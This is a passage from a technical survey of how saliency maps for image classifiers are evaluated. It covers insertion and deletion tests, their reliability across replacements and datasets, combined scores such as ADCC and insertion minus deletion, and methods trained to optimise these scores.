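If either part is enough for the classifier, missing B makes the deletion score much worse, because B keeps the class score high until the last step. The insertion score barely changes, since A alone has already raised the class score to 0.9. If the classifier needs both parts, missing B makes the insertion score much worse and barely changes the deletion score. A map that misses part of the evidence can therefore still do well on one of the tests, and which one depends on how redundant the evidence is.

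### Inserting is deleting backwards

A tester can also remove the least salient pixels first. A good map then keeps the class score high for as long as possible. Researchers call this order LeRF, for "least relevant first", and the usual one MoRF, for "most relevant first". Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that LeRF deletion is the insertion test under another name. Removing the $k$ least salient pixels leaves the $n-k$ most salient ones, so

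$$\text{Del}_{\text{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(T_{n-k}) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(T_k) = \text{Ins}.$$

For example, inserting A, C and B in turn gives the classifier an empty image, then A, then A and C, then everything. Deleting B, C and A gives it the same four images in reverse. (Gevaert and colleagues start their sums at $k=1$, so their two sides differ by the score on the full image minus the score on the empty one, divided by $n$. That difference is the same for every map and changes no ranking.)

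The identity holds only if both tests use the same replacement and the same steps, and run to the end. Gevaert and colleagues themselves stop deletion after 15% of the pixels to keep the images close to ordinary photos. LeRF deletion then uses only nearly complete images, while the first 15% of insertion uses nearly empty ones. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most evaluations change every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

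Common practice also breaks the identity by using different replacements for insertion and deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred photo because the classifier might mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain background for a balloon. They also report that blur gives every method a higher score, though this doesn't make the scores more trustworthy. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

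Cooper and colleagues followed this convention "as per the literature", and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses it. *FRInGe* (2026) instead uses one blurred copy of the photo for both tests, which preserves the identity, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur. When the replacements differ, a map that does well on insertion and badly on deletion may be good at finding sufficient regions, or it may just suit blur better than black. Picard and colleagues showed that changing the replacement alone can reorder the methods.

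### What an order leaves out

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, changed the values in a saliency map without changing their order. The resulting four maps ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot, but all had the same insertion and deletion scores. A map with nearly all its saliency on one pixel can therefore get the same scores as a map that spreads it almost evenly. The order of the pixels also doesn't show where the salient region ends. If a map is almost empty because the object is absent, its tiny remaining values still produce a full ranking.

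Gomez and colleagues propose extra scores that use the map's values, not just their order. Sparsity is the map's highest value divided by its average, after the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It measures how concentrated the map is and doesn't involve the classifier. Two others measure whether areas with larger values have larger effects on the class score, by correlating each area's value with the change in score when that area is deleted or inserted.

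On bird classifiers, these correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for deletion and from −0.12 to 0.04 for insertion. So in the insertion test, the values predicted the size of an effect no better than random numbers would. This may be partly due to the test itself, because the change each area causes depends on which areas came before it. In the photo of six seals, the first seal inserted would cause almost all of the change and the other five almost none.

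*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) observes that the first steps largely determine both scores. Once the class score has collapsed, the order of the remaining pixels barely matters. The two tests also favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) drew maps with the same method at several resolutions and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion.

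### The first reliability test

In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues were the first to test the reliability of these scores, with statistics that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and made maps for all 10,000 test photos. Their four saliency methods were the size of the gradient, gradient × image, deep Taylor decomposition (which, like LRP, passes relevance back through the layers) and SHAP, which approximates a fair division of the score among the pixels. For comparison, they also tested an edge detector, whose map depends only on the photo, not on the network. They replaced up to 100 of each photo's 1,024 pixels, in MoRF or LeRF order, with the average colour or random colours, and computed the AOPC.

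Tomsett and colleagues first checked whether a metric ranks the methods the same way on different photos. Krippendorff's alpha measures this as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. Here $D_o$ measures how much the rankings for different photos actually differ, and $D_e$ how much they would differ by luck alone. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every photo and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. The edge detector raised this value by consistently ranking low, and without it alpha fell to 0.37. The method that scores best on average therefore doesn't reliably give the best map for a particular photo.

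They also correlated the MoRF and LeRF results across the photos, separately for each source of maps. The correlation was 0.11 for the edge detector, 0.16 for deep Taylor decomposition, 0.28 for gradient size, 0.53 for gradient × image and 0.77 for SHAP. Partly because of this variation, they concluded that the metrics don't measure the same thing.

The signs of the correlations are even more troubling than their variation. A high AOPC is good in MoRF order but bad in LeRF order, so if both tests measure map quality, their scores should correlate negatively. A positive correlation means that on photos where a method did well in one order, it tended to do badly in the other. This is probably because the classifier's predictions are less secure on some photos, so its score falls quickly whichever pixels are removed.

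The average rankings of the methods also reversed. In MoRF order, gradient × image was best with the average colour, and SHAP was best with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition were best, SHAP came third and gradient × image came last. Since an edge detector beat real saliency methods, the test can't be measuring faithfulness alone.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition both give low values to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Replacing these with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs, so the class score stays high in LeRF order. In MoRF order, the tester recolours pixels along edges, which changes the contrast of an edge but doesn't remove it. Random colours destroy edges better, and both maps improved in MoRF order when the tester used them.

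The other reason is that only SHAP and gradient × image produce negative values. In LeRF order, the tester first removes the pixels that supposedly count against the class. That should raise the class score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the photos, so those scores could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 photos where confidence was at most 80%.

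Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and one dataset, and present their results as proof that the metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Noise, or different quantities

More photos or repetitions will bring two metrics together if they disagree because of noise, but will only make the disagreement clearer if they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) likewise distinguishes errors in measuring a fixed target from different choices of target. It proves that two metrics for text classifiers can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One metric keeps only the selected words and the other deletes them, so they resemble a single step of insertion and deletion, respectively.

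Noise can't explain the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found, since with 10,000 photos the uncertainty in each average was tiny. The low agreement between photos is harder to interpret. Filling pixels with a fixed colour gives the same result every time the test is repeated. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between images. For instance, maps of frogs scored better than those of other classes in MoRF order and worse in LeRF order. Random colours do add noise, and they cut the highest MoRF agreement from 0.48 to 0.22. But they also slightly raised the agreement in LeRF order, which noise can't explain.

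*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) provides further evidence that the orders measure different things. It ranked eight saliency methods on six models and four datasets using the ROAD test, which fills removed pixels less conspicuously. The rankings differed between MoRF and LeRF and between datasets, but stayed much the same across versions of a model saved at different points in training. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the differences, because it would probably have changed the rankings between versions too.

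Better filling doesn't reliably remove the disagreement. On photos of food, Rong and colleagues found that ROAD's filling made the two orders agree more when they retrained the classifier, but less when they didn't.

One simple explanation is the shape of the map. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) compares a compact map with a scattered one on a photo of a ship. Removing the compact map's top pixels can erase the ship's whole outline, so this map does well in MoRF order. In LeRF order, the compact map removes the entire sky, while the scattered map removes a little from everywhere and no part completely, so the scattered map does better. The extra damage from scattered holes can have the opposite effect, and *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) switched to an insertion test for this reason.

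Gevaert and colleagues repeated the reliability analysis on a larger scale, with 14 saliency methods and eight datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Besides insertion and deletion in both orders, their metrics included one that removes whole segments, several that correlate a map's values with the effect of random changes, and one that counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. This last metric, called minimal subset, again uses a single region, but the map's ranking determines which pixels it contains.

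Most pairs of metrics correlated only weakly, so Gevaert and colleagues agree that the metrics probably measure different properties. But MoRF and LeRF had strong negative correlations. If Gevaert and colleagues correlated the scores as defined, with low values good for MoRF and high values good for LeRF, the two orders agreed, unlike in the earlier experiment.

On ImageNet, versions of the same metric with different replacements also correlated well. MoRF deletion with the average colour had a correlation of 0.87 with the blurred version and 0.85 with the random one. Gevaert and colleagues computed these correlations over images, one method at a time. Two versions can give a method low scores on the same images and still rank different methods first, so the correlations don't support their conclusion that testing several replacements is largely redundant.

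The best method also depended on the data. DeepSHAP is a slower refinement of DeepLIFT. By most metrics it beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photos, but it lost on most of the handwritten digits.

Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise developers to run a small pilot on their own images and choose metrics with a high alpha and low correlations with one another. They recommend then comparing methods with statistical tests and reporting the share of images on which one method beats another. In their ImageNet example, they kept metrics with an alpha of at least 0.3, far below the usual threshold of 0.65. Even a high alpha doesn't prove that a metric is good, since the edge detector's consistent ranking raised the agreement between photos.

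### Picking the settings to favour a method

Because no setting is clearly correct, a researcher can look for one that makes a favoured method rank first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much they could favour a method using only settings common in the literature. They allowed three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur) and the choice to rescale the map's values or not, giving 18 combinations. They searched for the combination that most favoured each of LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP (a relative of LIME).

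On 500 small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win. The table gives deletion scores, and lower is better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because they apparently grow with the number of steps. On handwritten digits, one change of settings cut all three scores to about 48% of their former values, much as doubling the step size would. Wickstrøm and colleagues also report large improvements for single methods, some of which may only reflect such a change of scale. The changes in which method ranks first are real, but on 100 ImageNet photos Wickstrøm and colleagues could only narrow the plain gradient's lead.

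Their remedy, Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every allowed setting and averages the ranks. With $M$ methods and a set $A$ of allowed settings, method $m$ gets

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M},$$

where $R_m(a)$ is 0 for the method with the lowest score under setting $a$ and $M-1$ for the one with the highest. With three methods, the average rank is 0.33. Over four datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, so the top two were barely better than average and practically tied. On ImageNet this ranking put the plain gradient last, even though it had the best score in all four ImageNet comparisons that the paper prints.

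Averaging makes it harder to gain an advantage from one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to allow, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make manipulation easier. The ranks also depend on which other methods are compared, and each added setting requires more computation. If the settings measure different things, the average doesn't show which one a user needs.

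### Seven methods on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues applied these tests to a medical classifier in 2026. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, 116 of them for testing, and trained a vision transformer to label each scan as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The transformer was right 57% of the time. They tested seven saliency methods, changing 5% of the patches at each step. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and the fourth, attention masking, left it out of the transformer's calculations.

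The table shows five of the rankings tested. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The two methods below it combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much information each patch receives from the others.

| Ranking | Deletion, black | Deletion, attention masking | First 30% of deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 |
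| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 |

When patches were replaced with black, no method scored much better than a random order. The black was ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans, so the classifier was probably reacting more to the strange patches than to the missing tissue. Attention masking separated the methods clearly. Poolpol and colleagues consider it the soundest kind of removal, but it works only on transformers.

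They stress that whether Grad-CAM or gradient attention rollout ranked first depended on the replacement, the test and how much of the curve they counted. However, the two methods' 95% intervals overlap in every column of the table, so noise could explain the changes in rank.

Another reversal is too large to explain that way. Plain attention rollout, which uses no gradients, gives the same map for every class. It scored 0.413 on deletion with attention masking, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. For an equal comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative evidence wouldn't cancel. Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, well behind attention rollout, and the intervals no longer overlapped. Grad-CAM had scored better because its maps explained one particular class, which attention rollout isn't designed to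 do.

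## Combining sufficiency and destruction in one score

Insertion and deletion often rank maps differently, so a user who wants one map has to choose which test to rely on. Some researchers avoid this choice by combining the two into a single score. Dabkowski and Gal's four-term training objective already rewards a region for being sufficient for the prediction and for destroying the prediction when removed. But *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that Dabkowski and Gal didn't study how the resulting region differs from the one each condition would give alone.

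### What would make a combination reasonable

Adding two scores makes sense only if a gain of 0.1 means roughly the same on both. Insertion and deletion are both averages of the class score, so they share a unit, and subtracting deletion from 1 makes a higher value better on both. But the same gain can be much harder to get on one test than on the other. If a classifier's class score stays high when many pixels are missing, nearly every map gets a high insertion score and hardly any map gets a low deletion score.

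The combination also needs weights. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures two gaps for a region. One, $d_{\text{suf}}$, is the difference between the class score on the region alone and on the whole image. The other, $d_{\text{des}}$, is the difference between the score without the region and the score when everything has been replaced. The method then looks for a region of limited size that minimises

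$$\alpha\, d_{\text{suf}} + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{des}},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. No value of $\alpha$ suits every purpose. Somebody who wants to know which part of a scan is enough for a diagnosis would set it near 1, and somebody who wants to know what to hide to prevent the diagnosis would set it near 0. Equal weights are convenient, but that is no argument for them.

It also matters whether a high score on one test can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose one map scores 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for destruction, and another scores 0.5 on both. Adding the scores gives 1 for each map. The harmonic mean of two scores $a$ and $b$, $2ab/(a+b)$, gives 0.18 for the first map and 0.5 for the second, because it depends more on the lower score.

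A weighted sum limits this kind of compensation when the total is very small. If the weighted gap above is $\varepsilon$, then $d_{\text{suf}}$ is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ and $d_{\text{des}}$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$. With equal weights, neither gap can exceed 0.1 if the total is 0.05, but one gap could be as large as 1, which is complete failure on that test, if the total is 0.5.

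*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) suggests a possible reason to prefer the harmonic mean. It compares sufficiency and necessity to precision and recall, which researchers usually combine this way. It defines sufficiency as the probability of the outcome when a factor is present, and necessity as the probability that the factor is present when the outcome occurs. Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of cases with both factor and outcome, so their harmonic mean has a clear meaning. Insertion and deletion are averages over different edited images, so the analogy is a weak reason to combine them the same way.

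### A published harmonic mean

The best-known harmonic mean in this field is ADCC, which *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) proposed for Grad-CAM and similar methods, partly because a single value allows direct comparisons. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), its inventors had also shown that people can easily tamper with separate metrics, including insertion and deletion. The formula is

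$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}.$$

Average drop (AD) is the share of the class score lost when the map masks the photo. Coherency (Coh) is the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method makes from the masked photo, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Complexity (Com) measures how much the map marks in total.

The harmonic mean defeats the simplest trick. A map that marks the whole photo causes no drop, but its complexity is 1, so its ADCC is zero, whereas an ordinary average of the three parts could be as high as two-thirds. More careful tricks still work: *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) constructs trivial maps that do well on both average drop and complexity and get a misleadingly high ADCC. It proposes a replacement called ARCC. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues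 more generally that a combination has the same limitations as its parts.

ADCC also leaves out destruction. Average drop tests sufficiency, complexity measures size, and coherency checks a method against itself. In the photo of six seals, a map of one seal could score well on all three. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) therefore has to report the drop in confidence when the marked region is removed as a separate measure.

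### Subtracting deletion from insertion

A simpler score combines both tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) used it in *POLY-CAM*, on the grounds that a good map should do well on both. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, proposed an equivalent sum as a natural way to resolve disagreements between the tests. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, named it the symmetric relevance gain and gave a reason for using it beyond convenience.

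They start from a random order of removal. The reverse of a random order is also random, and inserting pixels is the same as deleting them backwards, so a random order has the same expected score on both tests if they use the same replacement. Call this score Rand. A map improves on it by

$$\text{Rand} - \text{Del} \quad \text{on deletion and} \quad \text{Ins} - \text{Rand} \quad \text{on insertion.}$$

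Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gain on deletion can't exceed Rand, and the gain on insertion can't exceed 1 − Rand. If a replacement barely disturbs the classifier and Rand is 0.9, a map can gain up to 0.9 on deletion but at most 0.1 on insertion. With a replacement that quickly ruins the prediction, insertion has more room. Adding the two gains gives

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{Rand} - \text{Del}) + (\text{Ins} - \text{Rand}) = \text{Ins} - \text{Del}.$$

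Rand cancels, so the tester doesn't need to compute it. A random map scores zero on average, and the upper limit is 1 whatever the replacement. (One formula in the preprint has the directions of the two tests swapped, so that a high deletion score and a low insertion score count as good. The paper's main diagram and the formulas that follow have them the right way round.)

This argument also favours a sum over a harmonic mean. With Rand at 0.9, a random order scores 0.9 on insertion and 0.1 on 1 − Del. With Rand at 0.5, it scores 0.5 on both. The sum gives both pairs, which are the same as in the earlier example, the same total. This is correct because both come from a map that contains no information. The harmonic mean would give the random map 0.18 or 0.5 depending on the replacement.

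For many photos, though, no map can reach the limit of 1. Suppose each of six seals covers 5% of a photo and any visible bit of a seal makes the classifier certain. The best possible map gets an insertion score close to 1, but the class score doesn't fall until all the seals are removed, so the map's deletion score is 0.30 and its combined score is about 0.70. With only one seal in the photo, the best map would score about 0.95. A lower score can therefore mean the photo has more redundant evidence, so scores are best compared on the same photos.

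Hama and colleagues give an example that shows why the comparison with a random order is useful. Their map for a photo of an albatross, which a network had recognised with confidence, highlighted the bird's eye and beak. They report insertion and deletion scores with four replacements, and the last column here gives the difference between the two scores.

| Replacement | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion |
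|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.201 | 0.270 | −0.069 |
| White | 0.175 | 0.366 | −0.191 |
| Average colour | 0.187 | 0.663 | −0.476 |
| Blur | 0.740 | 0.981 | −0.241 |

They interpret the deletion score of 0.270 to mean that the network stops recognizing the albatross after losing about 27% of the pixels. The insertion score of 0.201 is also the average when pixels are removed from least to most salient, so removing the supposedly unimportant pixels first hurt the prediction more, even though the deletion score sounds decent on its own. The map looks sensible, but it did worse than the average random order with all four replacements. This is only one photo, and scattered holes may again have caused much of the drop.

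Englebert and colleagues warn that such scores should never replace visual inspection, which they call the golden standard. But looking at a map can't show whether it is faithful, as in the example of the polar bear in the snow.

### Forty ways to run the same test

Blücher and colleagues checked whether the combined score gives more consistent rankings. They divided each of 100 ImageNet photos into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 pieces and filled the removed pieces in five ways: with the dataset's average colour, a colour from the same photo, parts of other training photos, a classical inpainting algorithm or a diffusion model. They used two versions of ResNet50, one trained on more heavily altered photos. In each of the 40 set-ups, they ranked six saliency methods and a random order.

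Deletion produced 17 different rankings and insertion produced 23, but the combined score produced only 7. Those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom, whereas the separate tests had disagreed about which method was best. For instance, when parts of other photos filled the gaps, deletion ranked Integrated Gradients above LRP and the plain gradient, while insertion ranked it below both. When the diffusion model filled the gaps, each test gave the ranking that the other had given with the photos.

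This improvement depends on adding the other test, which can change how the methods rank. Subtracting Rand alone can't, because within one set-up it is the same for every method. The differences between methods grew with Rand on deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank on insertion (−0.92), so the sum depends mostly on deletion when Rand is high and on insertion when it is low. Although the formula gives both tests equal weight, the test that separates the methods better has more influence on the ranking. This is probably sensible, though methods can differ widely for reasons other than faithfulness.

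The scores themselves also varied less. Over the 40 set-ups, LRP's gain had a variance of 0.0110 on deletion and 0.0128 on insertion, but only 0.0005 for the sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains. A change of set-up that raised one gain lowered the other by nearly as much, as the limits of Rand and 1 − Rand would suggest.

However, a method still gets a higher combined score if it replaces hidden pieces the same way as the test. Blücher and colleagues tested maps of Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a piece over many combinations of the other pieces. When the test filled gaps by classical inpainting, maps computed with the same inpainting scored 0.47, and maps computed with the average colour scored 0.40. Both beat LRP, which scored 0.35, the highest of the methods that don't work by hiding pieces, but a difference of 0.07 is large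 enough to change the ranking of methods with closer scores.

### When the two tests want different orders

Adding the tests is least controversial when the same map is best for both. Hama and colleagues prove that this holds for additive models, in which each input contributes a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount that input $i$ adds when we change its replacement back to its real value. The best order for both insertion and deletion goes from the largest $\delta_i$ to the smallest. For these models, any given order also has the same gain over a random one on both tests, so the sum of the gains is twice either of them. Sorting by $\delta_i$ in this way is still best for any increasing function of an additive model, such as the probability from a logistic regression.

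Neural networks aren't additive, because the effect of one part depends on which others are visible. Hama and colleagues handle this by giving each group of inputs its own term, which is the extra effect of the group beyond what its members and smaller groups contribute. On insertion, the term takes effect only when the last member of the group has arrived. On deletion, it disappears as soon as the first member has gone. For a group $u$ with the term $\Delta_u$, the total for both tests is

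$$(n+1)(\text{Ins} - \text{Del}) = \sum_{u} \big(n + 1 - \text{first}(u) - \text{last}(u)\big)\, \Delta_u,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\text{first}(u)$ and $\text{last}(u)$ are the positions of the group's first and last members in the map's order, and the sum is over all groups with at least one member.

The insertion and deletion tests can favour different orders. Suppose a photo shows two seals, and the classifier needs the head and body of the same seal to recognise it. The photo has six equal parts: two heads, two bodies and two patches of irrelevant background. Insertion works best if the map ranks both parts of one seal first, since that seal is then complete after two steps. Deletion works best if the map starts with one part from each seal, since removing those two parts leaves neither seal complete. If the class score is 1 with a complete seal and 0 without one, the first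 order scores 5/7 on insertion and 3/7 on deletion. An order that takes both heads first and then both bodies scores 4/7 and 2/7. The combined score, insertion minus deletion, is 2/7 for both, so it can't distinguish the order that is better for finding sufficient evidence from the one that is better for finding what to remove.

Random orders still average zero on the combined score, however strong the interactions are. Hama and colleagues prove this, and it follows from the earlier observation that the reverse of a random order is random. In their experiment on 2,000 electron collisions recorded at the CERN physics laboratory, they measured each score from a straight line between the network's output at the start and at the end. Random orders averaged 3.795 on insertion and −3.797 on deletion, so either score alone would have been misleading. For example, the plain gradient scored 1.707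 on insertion, which is positive but worse than random.

The agreement between the insertion and deletion tests also depended on the replacement values. For KernelSHAP, the correlation between the two tests was 0.82, −0.28 or 0.59, depending on how those values were chosen. The data were tables of measurements, so the exact numbers may not carry over to images.

### Different classifiers, same score

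The two toy classifiers from earlier, one needing either part A or part B and the other needing both, show what the combined score gains and loses. For a map that correctly ranks the parts A, B, C, the averages over the three steps are as follows.

| Classifier | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either" | 0.933 | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| "both needed" | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.6 |

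These averages leave out the starting image of each test, which the formulas in this report otherwise include. With only three steps, this omission adds 0.3 to every map's combined score, so a random order would average 0.3 instead of zero. With the starting images included, the correct map scores 0.225 on both classifiers. The wrong order A, C, B scores zero on both, the same as the average for a random order.

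The combined score improves on the separate tests because it penalises this mistake on both classifiers, while each separate test barely penalises it on one of them. It therefore favours maps that start with a region that is both sufficient and destroying, which is what Dabkowski and Gal wanted.

But the combined score can't tell the two classifiers apart, whatever the order. If $T_k$ again stands for the $k$ most salient parts and $\bar{T}_k$ for the rest, the score is

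$$\text{Ins} - \text{Del} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(f_c(T_k) - f_c(\bar{T}_k)\big).$$

The combined score depends only on the difference between the class score for a region alone and the class score for the rest of the image. Suppose the region is A and the rest is B and C. If either part is enough for the classifier, each scores 0.9 on its own. If the classifier needs both, each scores 0.1. The difference is zero in both cases, even though A alone is enough for the first classifier and nearly useless to the second.

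A harmonic mean has the same defect. The "either" classifier scores 0.933 on insertion and 0.667 on 1 − Del, while the "both needed" classifier scores 0.667 and 0.933. The two scores are swapped, so any equally weighted average is the same for both classifiers.

The separate gains over a random order distinguish the two classifiers. With the starting images included, the map gains 0.15 on deletion and 0.08 on insertion for the "either" classifier, and 0.08 on deletion and 0.15 on insertion for the other. Someone who wants to know whether a tumour classifier needs two signs together or either one alone would need the separate gains. The combined score may be enough for choosing between two maps of the same classifier.

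### Rankings that still change

Picard and colleagues repeated the test of the combined score with 10 replacements and 12 saliency methods, using 14,000 maps for a ResNet50. The ranking of the methods still changed depending on the replacement. They think the ranking in Blücher and colleagues' test was more stable because its replacements didn't remove much information from the photo.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Blücher and colleagues did include one harsh replacement, parts of other training photos, which made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. A ranking of twelve methods also has more chances to change than a ranking of six, especially when some methods are nearly tied. Picard and colleagues say the combined score is as unstable as deletion and insertion, although they had found insertion fairly stable on the same type of network. They don't report the number of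 rankings or any other measure of the combined score's stability, so it is hard to say how much worse their result is.

*Learn to Rank* tested nine saliency methods, one of them in two versions, on a vision transformer and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. It filled removed pixels with black, the average colour or blur. The combined score ranked the ten entries in the same order with all three replacements. Insertion and deletion each gave two different orders, though only neighbouring entries changed places. So the combined score can be very steady, but these three replacements are much less varied than Picard and colleagues' ten.

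The three-pixel linear classifier from earlier shows that no combination of this kind can be steady in general when the replacement for removed pixels changes. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the order 2, 3, 1 has a combined score of +1 and the order 1, 3, 2 has −1. If it means darkening the pixel by 1, the two scores swap. Insertion and deletion have the same best order on a linear classifier, so changing the replacement moves both scores in the same direction, and adding them can't cancel the change.

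The combined score thus removes the effect of a replacement that is equally gentle or harsh on all maps, but not the effect of one that changes which pixels matter. One response is to repeat the combined test with a second replacement, as *MambaLIFT* (2026) does with the average colour and then blur, on the same maps of 1,000 images.

### Maps trained on the score

Once there is a single number, a method can also optimise it directly. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps with a low value of

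$$\lambda_{\text{del}}\,\text{Del} - \lambda_{\text{ins}}\,\text{Ins},$$

with both weights set to 1. Apart from a small penalty on isolated peaks, this is the symmetric relevance gain with its sign reversed.

Ordinary training can't optimize the score directly, because a map's ranking changes in jumps. A tiny change in one value either leaves the pixels' order unchanged or swaps two of them. The method therefore replaces the strict ranking with a soft one, in which each region belongs to the top $k$ to a degree between 0 and 1. The edited photo blends each region's original content with its replacement in that proportion, so the class score changes smoothly with the map.

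To guard against maps that exploit quirks of individual pixels, the training also removes whole squares from a grid whose size and position vary at random. Producing a map takes a single pass, but the user can refine it by continuing the training for a few steps on that photo.

The table compares the trained network with two other methods on a vision transformer. TIS hides different subsets of the transformer's patches. MDA optimises the order of patches separately for each photo, also to improve insertion and deletion. The average drop is a percentage, and lower is better. ROAD here means the difference between its two removal orders. MAS is a variant of insertion minus deletion that also accounts for the map's values.

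| Method | Insertion − deletion | Average drop | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Trained network | 0.473 | 15.9 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| Trained network, refined | 0.527 | 12.5 | – | – |

The first two columns cover all 50,000 photos and the last two cover 5,000. Without refinement, the network didn't beat every other method on the score it was trained for. It did beat them all on ROAD, which suggests that it hadn't just learned to exploit one way of replacing pixels. But ROAD also removes pixels in both orders, so it closely resembles the training objective. On average drop, which uses the map as a mask, TIS was better than both versions of the network.

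MDA's results show how much an optimised score can depend on the settings. On the 5,000 photos and with the replacements that its developers chose, MDA scored 0.624 and TIS 0.565, but TIS scored higher on the full set with three replacements. The developers' test used black for deletion and blur for insertion, so Rand doesn't cancel and a random map wouldn't necessarily score zero. The photos also differed, because the smaller set contains only those that the classifier recognised with high confidence.

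However a map was produced, a high score shows that the classifier lost confidence when the marked regions were removed and regained it when they were restored. A high score is also some evidence that a method's maps are faithful in general, provided the method was developed without using the test. If the method was trained to maximise the score, a high value mainly shows that the training succeeded, and the rest of the evidence has to come from independent tests. *Learn to Rank* itself describes insertion and deletion as proxies that are sensitive to how the removed regions are replaced.

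In one of its experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on photos in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it then recognised sunglasses in every photo with a circle. The map-making network had learned from the original transformer, and its first maps highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The maps shifted to the circle only during refinement, which used the altered transformer's responses. This suggests that the score is a useful training signal, because refining the maps with it revealed the planted shortcut. But the map-making network doesn't run the classifier unless its maps are refined, so its unrefined map of a photo would be the same for both transformers.

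The score may not reveal such a mistake on ordinary photos. When the researchers took a map-making network trained to explain one transformer and used it to explain another with larger or smaller patches, the combined score fell only from 0.715 to 0.650 in one direction and from 0.723 to 0.683 in the other. They present this as a practical advantage because it saves retraining. The two transformers may simply use similar parts of the photos they classify correctly, but maps trained to explain one still got more than 90% of the usual score as explanations of the other.

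## Conditions that removal tests do not check

A removal test changes one photo and runs one classifier on the results, so it does not show how the map would look for another class, a slightly different photo or another classifier. In one of the tests by Tomsett and colleagues, even an edge detector, which ignores the classifier, scored better than real saliency methods. Researchers have therefore proposed further conditions for saliency methods, most of which describe how a map should change, or stay the same, when something else changes.

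### Randomising the classifier

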